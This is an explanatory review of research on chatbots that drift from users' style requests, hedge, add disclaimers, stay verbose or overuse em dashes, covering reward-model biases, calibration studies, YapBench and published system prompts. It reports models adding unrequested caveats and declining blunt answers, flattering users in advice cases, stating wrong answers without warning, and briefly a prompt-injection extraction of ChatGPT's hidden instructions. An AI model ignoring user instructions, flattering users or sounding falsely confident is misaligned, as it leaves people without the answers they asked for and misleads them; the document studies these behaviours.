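A model may follow a style request at first and return to its default a few turns later. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) tested this on five spoken language models, which take speech as input and reply in speech. At the start of each conversation, the user asked the model to use one speaking style throughout, such as a sad tone, an Indian English accent or a slow pace. A simulated user then kept the conversation going until the model had spoken four times. With 10 styles and 100 topics, each model had 1,000 conversations.

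The researchers measured how often the first reply followed the request, then averaged the drop from that rate over the next three replies. If the rate starts at 90% and then falls to 60%, 40% and 30%, the drops are 30, 50 and 60 percentage points, which average about 47. When the models were asked to speak sadly, the average drop was 65.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 26.7 for GPT-4o and 21.3 for Gemini Live.

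The models were best at maintaining happy and neutral tones and a North American accent. The researchers suspected that these were the models' defaults. To check, they used automatic classifiers to detect them in conversations where the user had asked only for a certain volume or speed. Most of the models did speak that way without being asked. The styles that faded tended to be those that differed from the default, as would be expected if the defaults persist over a conversation.

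Forgetting doesn't explain the decline in the commercial models. When the researchers asked them to restate the original instruction before later replies, GPT-4o mini recalled the sad tone every time. Restating the instruction also reduced the average drop from 65.3 points to 30.3. The researchers could inspect attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, in the open model Step-Audio 2 mini. The share of attention going to the instruction fell from about 8% in the first reply to under 1% in the fourth. That fits the decline, but some of the fall is inevitable as a conversation gets longer, and the researchers didn't test whether lower attention caused the change in style.

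Most of this evidence concerns sound, so it applies only partly to written answers. The most relevant part is a separate analysis in which GPT-5 mini classified the emotion in transcripts of the angry and sad conversations. The requested emotion faded from the words as well as the voice, so a written style can also wear off, at least in models that also produce speech.

The results don't show that a request for brevity wears off in the same way. In the conversations about speed, where the researchers counted words, replies became shorter over time, probably because the topics ran out. Text chatbots may also keep following instructions for longer than these spoken models, so the size of the decline is a poor guide to how they behave. The method is still useful, though. Checking only the first answer can miss a default that returns by the fourth, and asking a model to repeat the instruction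 helps show whether it has forgotten the instruction or is failing to act on it.

### Isolating the effect of preference training

The experiment that applied extra DPO to Meta's chat models comes closest to a proper causal test, but both models had already been through preference training. A better test would compare versions of one model from before and after that training, such as those of Tülu 3.

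Researchers would ask both versions the same questions, with and without the instruction "be brief", and record the share of answers above some fixed length. In this invented example, the first row shows the results before preference training, and the other two show possible results afterwards.

| Version | Long answers, no request | Long answers, brevity requested | The request divides the odds by |
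|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| After, if only the default changes | 95% | 54% | 16 |
| After, if the request also loses force | 95% | 80% | about 5 |

In the second and third rows, a user who asks for brevity gets long answers more often than before. In the second row, the only cause is the model's longer default, and the request has as much effect as before. In the third, preference training has also weakened the effect of the request. An experiment that tested only prompts asking for brevity would find harm in both cases but could not show whether the request had lost any of its effect.

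Testing requests for longer answers as well as shorter ones would help distinguish two effects of preference training. The model should respond less to both requests if training had made it worse at following instructions in general, but less only to the request for brevity if training had left it with a habit of writing at length. Formatting could be tested the same way, by comparing a request for plain paragraphs with a request for a list.

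Preference training changes many things at once, so a clear difference between the supervised model and the preference-trained version wouldn't show that labellers' liking for long answers was responsible. To test that, researchers could train a third version on the same prompts, with preference pairs chosen so that the longer answer wins exactly half the time. If this version responded to "be brief" as well as the supervised model did, and the ordinary preference-trained version didn't, the preference for length in the data would be the likely cause.

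## Hedging and requests for blunt answers

Most of the evidence suggests that labellers and reward models disfavour plain admissions of doubt. Other hedging may have the same cause as long answers, with labellers preferring caution, reward models learning to favour it, and chatbots qualifying too much as a result. OpenAI's researchers suspected something similar when InstructGPT would not say what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin.

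### How reward models score an admission of doubt

Fein and colleagues tested this on the five reward models from their length experiment. They took questions with known answers from four sets, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. For each question they compared plain answers with copies that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

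correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

On this view, a hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful but improves a wrong one by warning the reader. A correct answer should still beat a wrong one, whether or not either is hedged. The first two columns of figures below are equally weighted averages across the four question sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer, in points |
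|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

Overall, all five reward models scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged one. The only exception on a single question set was the AllenAI model, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on general knowledge. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one on only 26.5% of the school mathematics questions.

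The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question correctly. When Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the correct answer first, it scored the plain version of that answer higher than the hedged one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the question set. When it got the question wrong, it still scored the plain version higher in 87% to 100% of cases. Training on such scores would teach a policy to drop the hedge whether or not it could answer correctly.

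The standard here is the researchers' ranking rather than human preference, since nobody asked people to judge the same pairs. A correct answer still shouldn't score below a wrong one, though some readers may well find "I'm not entirely sure" irritating in front of a simple sum.

An earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), also found that the older DeBERTa model scored uncertain replies lower. The study gave the model questions about capital cities with replies in 30 different wordings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain wording means that labellers would pick the plain version more than 99% of the time.

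The labellers' own preference against expressions of uncertainty was much weaker. In the public datasets behind that reward model, these expressions appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, labellers chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, but labellers may have preferred correct answers. In the same study's tests of language models, answers with uncertain wording were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for those with confident wording. If the hedged texts in the preference data were also worse on average, a labeller with no opinion about hedging would still reject them more often. A reward model could then learn to penalise the wording itself, much as it can learn to reward length.

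Labellers can also mistake confidence for accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a 2023 paper, raised the possibility that people are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds assertive.

### Confidence before and after preference training

Reward models can also favour high confidence when a model states it as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test set and gave one copy of each a random confidence score between 7 and 10, and an otherwise identical copy a random score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even for answers that the test set labelled as the worse of a pair.

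Fein and colleagues also tried this with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high". Ideally, a reward model would score "high" above the other labels mainly on questions it could answer. The correlation between the label a model scored highest and whether it had picked the right answer was roughly zero for DeBERTa and 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five. The scores of some newer reward models therefore depend modestly on whether confidence is justified.

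Language models show a similar bias toward confidence after preference training. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning gave a wide spread of ratings, while the versions trained further with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones. In a study of wording, Zhou and colleagues found that OpenAI's pretrained and supervised GPT-3 models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with reinforcement learning expressed certainty more often.

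Leng and colleagues tested whether the reward was responsible by changing it. They gave a reward model extra training on paired responses so that it would score the better answer higher when it came with high confidence and the worse answer higher when it came with low confidence. They then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On grade-school mathematics, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than after ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A control model trained on the same prompts with the original reward model was less well calibrated, so practice at stating confidence does not explain the improvement.

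Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

The method removes the confidence rating from an answer, scores the answer with the reward model, and then adjusts the score based on the stated confidence. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 points if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.6 if it states 20%. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 points at 90% confidence and gains 0.6 at 20%. Because the method uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, a reward model that overrated long answers would also train the policy to state high confidence in them.

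These experiments link the reward to overconfidence more directly than any of the length experiments link it to ignored instructions. But the models were small, and the prompts asked them to state their confidence as a number, whereas an ordinary user sees only the doubt a chatbot expresses without being asked.

### Answers that mention the other side

A model can sound certain of its facts and still avoid taking a position. In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured vague answers. This is some evidence that rewards encourage models to avoid taking positions, although the study's questions didn't ask for one.

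In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Parent and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for blunt answers. They used 4,738 prompts to ask 23 yes-or-no questions about 205 national and ethnic groups, typically whether people from a country should have a right such as owning property. All the rights came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the researchers expected a clear yes every time.

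An answer counted as hedging if it mentioned an opposing view, even in passing. Answers were exempt if they raised the view only to refute it, or if they described how well a country protects the right in practice. Two language models judged each answer, and both had to agree for it to count as hedging. A separate measure recorded answers that failed to affirm the right.

| Model | Groups with at least one hedged answer | Groups with at least one answer that didn't affirm the right |
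|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

These percentages overstate how common hedging was, because a group counts if even one of its 23 answers was hedged. No group received more than six hedged answers from any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest percentage in the table, therefore hedged between 1% and 8% of its answers. It also affirmed every right for nearly all groups, so most of its hedged answers affirmed the right and then mentioned the other side, which is a milder fault than refusing to commit.

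No model hedged on slavery or torture, and hedging was most common on the right to take part in elections. For four of the seven models, hedging also depended significantly on which group the question named, though hedges were so rare that the statistical test may not be very reliable. A general reward for hedging wouldn't by itself explain why models hedge about elections but not slavery. They may have learned these distinctions from how people write about contested subjects, or from company policies on political topics. Javed and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

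The popular explanation has more support when users ask for personal advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people on 3,027 questions about relationships, loneliness and similar problems. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, found indirect language in 87% of the models' answers and 20% of the human ones. The paper also found that preference datasets reward socially sycophantic answers, meaning those that protect the user's self-image too much.

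That category includes comforting the user and accepting a doubtful premise as well as indirect language, so those other behaviours may explain more of the dataset result. The measure of indirect language is also broad. One of the paper's examples is a reply offering "strategies that might help", which makes a suggestion but doesn't express doubt about a fact. A reward model could score that phrase highly and still penalise "I'm not entirely sure".

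### Where disclaimers might come from

The cause of disclaimers is harder to trace. In the PRISM ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, people gave lower scores to answers with more refusals or AI disclaimers, which counts against the idea that chatbots add warnings because raters like them. Safety training is a more likely source, since OpenAI's reward signal for safety is separate from the one for whether users like an answer. A company's written rules can also call for warnings, which chatbots can then learn through its labellers or from model-written examples.

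In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models drop safety caveats for users who claim expertise. They asked five open-weight models 50 harmless questions that touched on safety. Caveats appeared in 90.8% of answers to an anonymous user, 94.4% to someone claiming to be a physician, 89.6% to someone claiming to be a pharmacology researcher, and 99.2% to a patient who had just received a prescription.

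Claiming expertise made little difference, and the models still gave caveats despite a system prompt telling them to answer "accurately and concisely". This is consistent with a safety rule that applies to all users. But one of the questions was why you should never mix bleach and ammonia, which nobody could answer without giving a warning, and the physician hadn't asked for fewer caveats. Neither study compared versions of a model from before and after safety training, which researchers would need to do to trace disclaimers to that training.

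### Asking a model to be blunt

Researchers appear to have studied requests such as "be blunt" or "skip the caveats" much less than word limits. The closest experiments test something slightly different.

Zhou and colleagues tested the opposite request by asking models to include wording about certainty in their answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several Llama 2 chat models. Only 5% of answers included such wording with the ordinary prompt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for it, so the models could change this behavior on request. Even then, about 24% of answers expressed certainty and 17% expressed doubt, although some of the prompts asked specifically for expressions of uncertainty. On factual questions like these, asking the models not to hedge would have changed little.

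Advice may be different. Cheng and colleagues report that neither prompting nor fine-tuning easily removed some types of social sycophancy, though this isn't specific evidence about indirect language.

They also tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one version of the test, they told the models to reply only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). A one-word verdict leaves no room for hedging, but it can still flatter the user, so it may be less honest than a hedged answer. On these posts, the models cleared the user in 42% of the cases where Reddit readers had found fault.

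Small changes in wording can also alter how much a model hedges. When Javed and colleagues added "Given their history" to questions about rights, hedging rose in all seven models. Asking whether a group should be denied a right had mixed effects, and some models responded with a clearer endorsement. A test of bluntness would therefore need several phrasings of each question. It would also need to count doubt, disclaimers and failures to take a position separately, because asking a model to "be blunt" might remove one and leave the others.

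### Wrong answers with no warning

A low hedge rate isn't necessarily good. Sadi and colleagues gave the same five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. They guessed on the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear questions.

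Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but not "likely" or "generally", so some of these answers were mildly qualified. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used strongly assertive words such as "definitely". Most of the unhedged wrong answers were probably plain statements, which gave the reader no reason to doubt them.

The hedges that did appear were weak evidence of a mistake. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Wording scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

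The models attempted about 1,170 answers and hedged about 200 of them, of which about 128 were wrong and 72 were right. These figures suggest that if a model obeyed an instruction to drop every hedge, users would avoid about 72 false alarms but lose about 128 justified warnings. Another 390 or so wrong answers had no hedge, so these models' bigger problem is hedging too little.

The instruction in the system prompt to answer concisely may have contributed, since hedges add words. Length penalties during training could have a similar effect.

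### When a qualification should stay

Suppose a user asks whether a plant will survive the winter outdoors and demands a yes or no. If such plants survive about two winters in three, "Probably" is accurate and as short as "Yes". Answering "Yes" would follow the instruction more closely but overstate the plant's chances. The uncertainty doesn't justify a reply with three paragraphs on soil and drainage.

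The main argument for keeping hedges like "Probably" is that people assume an answer without them is confident. Zhou and colleagues showed participants the openings of an AI system's replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that expressed certainty. When the reply expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look it up. A user who asks for no hedges may therefore forget that the answers now sound equally certain whether or not the model has good grounds for them.

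Hedges can also indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that gives the model's own answer separately from what a supplied text claims. With a Qwen model, the model's own answers were correct 79.9% of the time when worded confidently, 41.7% with wording such as "likely", and 28.3% with wording such as "not sure". Removing these hedges would leave about 220 answers, only 36% of them correct, in the same tone as the rest. However, the system gave no indication of certainty in 67% of its answers.

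The argument for dropping hedges is that they are often badly placed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to the messages from an AI partner that they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When the AI system placed hedges using its own estimate of uncertainty, acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the errors it flagged and 18.4 points on correct messages. Neither change was statistically significant, so the study may have been too small to measure them, but there was no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct messages from wrong ones.

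Needless hedging does harm too. Zhou and colleagues also ran a game in which players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and could look the answer up for no points. Players averaged 66% in the early rounds when the AI system sometimes hedged correct answers, compared with 76% when it was sometimes confident about wrong ones. After the system's wording became reliable, the players who had seen needless hedging recovered to 98%, while those who had seen false confidence reached only 86%. Each group had just 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that false confidence does longer-lasting damage.

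Researchers also disagree about how to interpret hedging. Cheng and colleagues count indirect advice as a sign of sycophancy, because it can withhold firm guidance from someone who needs it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives a reply credit for phrases such as "I think" and "it depends", on the grounds that they show openness to another person's view and make an argument less likely. A change that improves a chatbot's score on one measure could therefore lower its score on the other.

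In *FIGS* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna write replies aimed only at minimising comfort, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. The replies passed the tests from *Social Sycophancy*, but most failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. Someone who asks for bluntness may accept such cold replies, but they are a poor default for other users.

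The dispute over hedging on moral questions is partly about whether there are two sides to report. Javed and colleagues accept that hedging can be right when an answer is uncertain or several views are justifiable, but argue that basic human rights are not such a case. Their argument is persuasive for slavery but harder to apply to the right of return, where governments may accept the principle and dispute who counts as a citizen. Even there, answering yes and explaining that dispute in one sentence would be closer to a blunt answer than a balanced essay.

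Disclaimers are usually easier to leave out. A physician who asks a chatbot not to include referrals learns nothing from being told to see a doctor, and omitting that advice doesn't make the rest of the answer less accurate. But a warning about a dangerous interaction with a drug the physician hasn't mentioned is more useful, because it may change what they prescribe.

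## What deployed chatbots do

### Default length on simple questions

Many of the experiments so far used small or old models. The broadest comparison of default response length in more recent models is *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), which tested 76 models on prompts that need only a very short answer.

Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts. Sixty are meaningless or ambiguous, such as "42" or "fix this", and the researchers think a chatbot should reply with a short question or acknowledgement. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for one command or line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered clear and sufficient, then calculated

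excess length = max(0, characters in the model's answer − characters in the shortest sufficient answer)

The shortest answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0". One sample reply also gives the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities and pressure, which brings it to 147 characters, an excess length of 146. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median excess lengths in the three categories. The table shows nine of the 76 models.

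| Model | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 135 | 96.5 | 715.5 | 315.7 |
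| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The median YapIndex was about 274 characters, or roughly 45 words, which is a few unneeded sentences. The worst models added several paragraphs. Many models were brief in one category and wordy in another. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, typically added 4 characters to a line of code and 263 to a fact. A uniform bonus for length wouldn't explain that difference by itself.

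Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this size would turn up by chance more than one time in ten if release date made no difference. The shortest answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from the same series as the ChatGPT that OpenAI had called excessively verbose. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also been through preference training, so such training doesn't always produce long answers to simple questions.

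YapBench measures how wordy chatbots are by default, not whether they stay wordy when users ask for brevity. Its prompts set no length limit and never repeat a request for brevity. Some coding prompts ask for a "one-liner", but that describes the code rather than the whole reply. *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study cited by Borisov and colleagues, found that GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, despite instructions to be concise.

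### ChatGPT and the em dash

The best-known complaint about chatbots ignoring style instructions is about ChatGPT's use of the em dash, a long dash that sets off part of a sentence. ChatGPT used it so often that many readers took it as a sign of machine-written text. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, it kept using the mark after users told it not to.

On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions, a setting that applies across conversations. OpenAI confirmed the improvement, but heise's *Sam Altman* notes that the company didn't remove em dashes from ChatGPT's default style. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* describes users who still got em dashes despite the instruction and posted them in replies to Altman. A request typed into the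 chat might still fail, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*.

These reports are good evidence that a default can persist despite an explicit request, and poor counting can't explain the failures. But they don't show how often ChatGPT failed before or after the change. An instruction can also greatly reduce a habit and still seem to have failed. Suppose ChatGPT would normally use ten em dashes in a long answer, and the instruction gives it a 90% chance of avoiding each one. The average falls to one, but about 65% of such answers still contain at least one em dash, so users who get them may conclude that ChatGPT ignored the instruction.

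It is also unclear what OpenAI changed. Two days before Altman's post, the company released a model that its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes as better at following instructions, so new training may have helped. OpenAI could also have changed how it passes custom instructions to the model. Gizmodo suggests that OpenAI gave them more weight, but this is a guess.

The text around a setting can strongly affect how a chatbot applies it. When custom instructions first appeared in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, shared hidden text that another developer had extracted from ChatGPT. It described the user's profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests". This description applied to what users had written about themselves, and OpenAI may have replaced it long before 2025. But similar wording could weaken a user's request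 without any change to the model's training.

### Asking for no Markdown and no em dashes

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how well twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek follow requests to avoid formatting. Each model wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, both without any style instruction and with an instruction to use flowing paragraphs and no Markdown, headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. Most models wrote ten essays each way, and none had a system prompt.

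Ten of the twelve models used some Markdown by default, at up to 6.3 features per 1,000 words. When told to write plain prose, nine of the ten used none, and Claude Haiku 3.5 fell from 5.4 features per 1,000 words to 0.9.

Essays are an easy test, however, because people normally write them in paragraphs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used no Markdown in its essays even without the instruction. On the real user prompts in Wang and colleagues' study, it averaged about 17 headings, bold markers and list items per answer. A request for plain paragraphs may be harder to follow when the model usually answers that kind of question with a list.

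In a second experiment, four of the models also received a version of the instruction that banned em dashes by name. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No style instruction | No Markdown | No Markdown and no em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

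Only the last column, which gives rates under an explicit ban on em dashes, tests whether models keep using them after being told not to. A request to avoid Markdown doesn't rule out em dashes, because they are ordinary punctuation. Under the ban, GPT-4.1 used them at about a third of its default rate and DeepSeek V3 at about a fifth. GPT-4.1's rate was still slightly above the 3.23 per 1,000 words that Freeburg found in eight published essays by people. In 5,000-word essays on three topics, the ban only halved GPT-4.1's rate, from 14.0 to 7.0. The complaints about ChatGPT were therefore plausible for at least one OpenAI model of that period.

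Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly as many em dashes as DeepSeek V3 by default but none when told not to, so a model can drop even a strong habit on request. GPT-5.4 also followed the ban, although it used few em dashes by default. Freeburg put the ban in the prompt and reached the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), so by early 2026 at least one OpenAI model could follow the request without ChatGPT's custom instructions. This doesn't settle what OpenAI changed in November 2025.

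### Markdown or human preferences?

Freeburg traces chatbots' use of em dashes to pretraining data, which includes large amounts of Markdown from sites such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit. In Markdown, dashes mark list items and breaks between sections. On this account, models learn to divide text into parts, and when a user bans headings and bullets, they still use the em dash because it is the one divider that is also normal in prose. Training on human feedback then strengthens or weakens the habit.

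Freeburg compared essays written by the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with essays written by the finished chatbot. The pretrained version produced 28 Markdown features in 8,186 words, and the chatbot produced 5 in 9,241 words. The model therefore used some Markdown before preference training, and later training reduced it. This counts against the popular explanation that preference training causes the formatting, at least for this model and task. But Zhang and colleagues found that preference training greatly increased bold text and lists in another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the direction of the effect depends on the training and probably on the task.

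The em dash results support the Markdown account much less strongly. The pretrained Llama used four em dashes in all, or 0.49 per 1,000 words, less than a sixth of the average in the human essays. Any model that learned from human writing would probably use a few, whether or not that writing contained Markdown.

The differences between companies suggest that later training matters more than Markdown in web text. Without a style instruction, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words in the main experiment, GPT-5.4 used 1.43, and both Llama chatbots used none. If these models learned from similar web text, its Markdown can't explain such a wide range. Freeburg also cites a post in which Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes to suit users' preferences. This supports a preference-based explanation fairly directly, but it doesn't establish that the adjustment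 came through a reward model. Differences in the companies' pretraining data and supervised examples could also contribute.

Freeburg sees the two accounts as complementary, with pretraining supplying the habit and later training setting its strength. This is possible but hard to test, as Freeburg admits, because a high rate can be explained as amplification and a low one as suppression. The habit could have come from other sources, such as older books with many em dashes. Or raters may think em dashes look sophisticated. Freeburg objects that this wouldn't explain why em dashes remain under a ban on Markdown when other signs of polished writing, such as semicolons, don't. But the study didn't count semicolons, and there is no obvious reason for a ban on Markdown to remove either mark.

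### How companies set length and format

Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude chatbots. In *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 24 July, it asks for answers that are "focused, brief, and concise", with short caveats and a high-level summary unless the user wants more. It allows lists when the user asks for them or when they make complicated material clearer.

The same prompt calls for some of the habits that users complain about. Claude should mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser when it answers legal or financial questions. If a user demands a yes or no on a complex or contested issue, Claude may decline and explain why a short answer wouldn't be appropriate. So when someone asks for one word and gets a paragraph, the reason may be company policy, and some disclaimers can be explained without reference to labellers' preferences.

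These instructions change often. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) found that Anthropic added the lines about brevity and short caveats when it replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026), which uses a leaked copy of the newer prompt, reports that the formatting rules changed too. Anthropic had told Fable 5 to write reports and explanations without bullets unless the user asked for a list. It allowed Fable 5.1 to use lists wherever they make the answer clearer, but told it always to comply when a user explicitly asks for no formatting.

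Breunig thinks the old rule partly explains why Fable 5 and Opus 5 wrote dense paragraphs that were really bulleted lists. If so, a system prompt can remove the bullets and still leave the text structured as a list. But the explanation fits Fable 5 better than Opus 5, because Opus 5's published prompt doesn't have that rule.

In an earlier system prompt, Anthropic had also told Claude to follow users' requests for minimal formatting. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before the company told it to stop. On that reading, Claude sometimes kept its formatting after users had asked for none, though Anthropic may have added the rule as a precaution.

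OpenAI's April 2025 *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) lets users override its defaults. Some of these defaults are guidelines, which context can override without an explicit request. For example, asking for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI (2026) says that tone and style defaults are also guidelines. It acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules, and it treats such conflicts as serious bugs. By that standard, a chatbot that stays long-winded after a user asks for brevity is malfunctioning.

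Users can also adjust responses through ChatGPT's custom instructions, personality presets and memory, or through Claude's saved preferences and writing styles. Some models have verbosity settings.

### Separating training from settings

With so many controls, an outsider can't tell from a chatbot's answers what it learned in training. Suppose training leaves one model four times as likely to write a long answer as a short one, and a hidden instruction to be brief divides those odds by four. A second model has no hidden instruction and is equally likely to write either. Both models give long answers half the time, although only the first has a trained preference for length.

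Reading the published prompts helps only a little. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. A prompt can also change while the model's name stays the same. Willison lists two for Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025 and January 2026, so a user who noticed a change in style between those dates couldn't assume that Anthropic had retrained the model.

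Researchers can avoid the app's prompt by using the API, as YapBench and Freeburg's main experiments did. Leaving out that prompt makes their results better evidence about training, but it also means they may not match what people see in the app. API settings can still change the results. Turning on reasoning cut DeepSeek V3.2's YapIndex from 426 to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800. These scores count only the visible answer, not the reasoning.

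A test run without a system prompt may still include hidden instructions. Borisov and colleagues supplied no system prompt, but in one of their examples, the reasoning of Olmo-3.1-32B-Think repeatedly mentions a system prompt with an instruction to reply concisely. The service running the model may have added that prompt, or the model may have invented it. Researchers can check for added prompts when they run an open model on their own computers, as Freeburg did with Llama, but not when they test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

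## Evaluation that corrects for length and style

Developers often choose which version of a chatbot to release by counting how many head-to-head comparisons each one wins. If the judge favours long answers, developers may release the wordiest version, even if the reward model had no length bias.

The AlpacaEval test uses a language model as a cheap substitute for human judges. For each of 805 requests, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

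Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length changes a model's win rate. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. Claude 2.1 normally scored about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.7% and 15.8%), but the request for detail raised its score to 24.4%.

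Human votes can also influence the choice of model. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models. The site's policy lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately (LMArena, 2025). According to Arena's *FAQ*, this feedback can influence "which models move forward". In April 2025, the site said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The statement didn't mention length or formatting, but it shows that a developer had tailored a model to win votes.

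### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model's answer wins) = logistic(model term + length term + prompt term)

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) / s)

prompt term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

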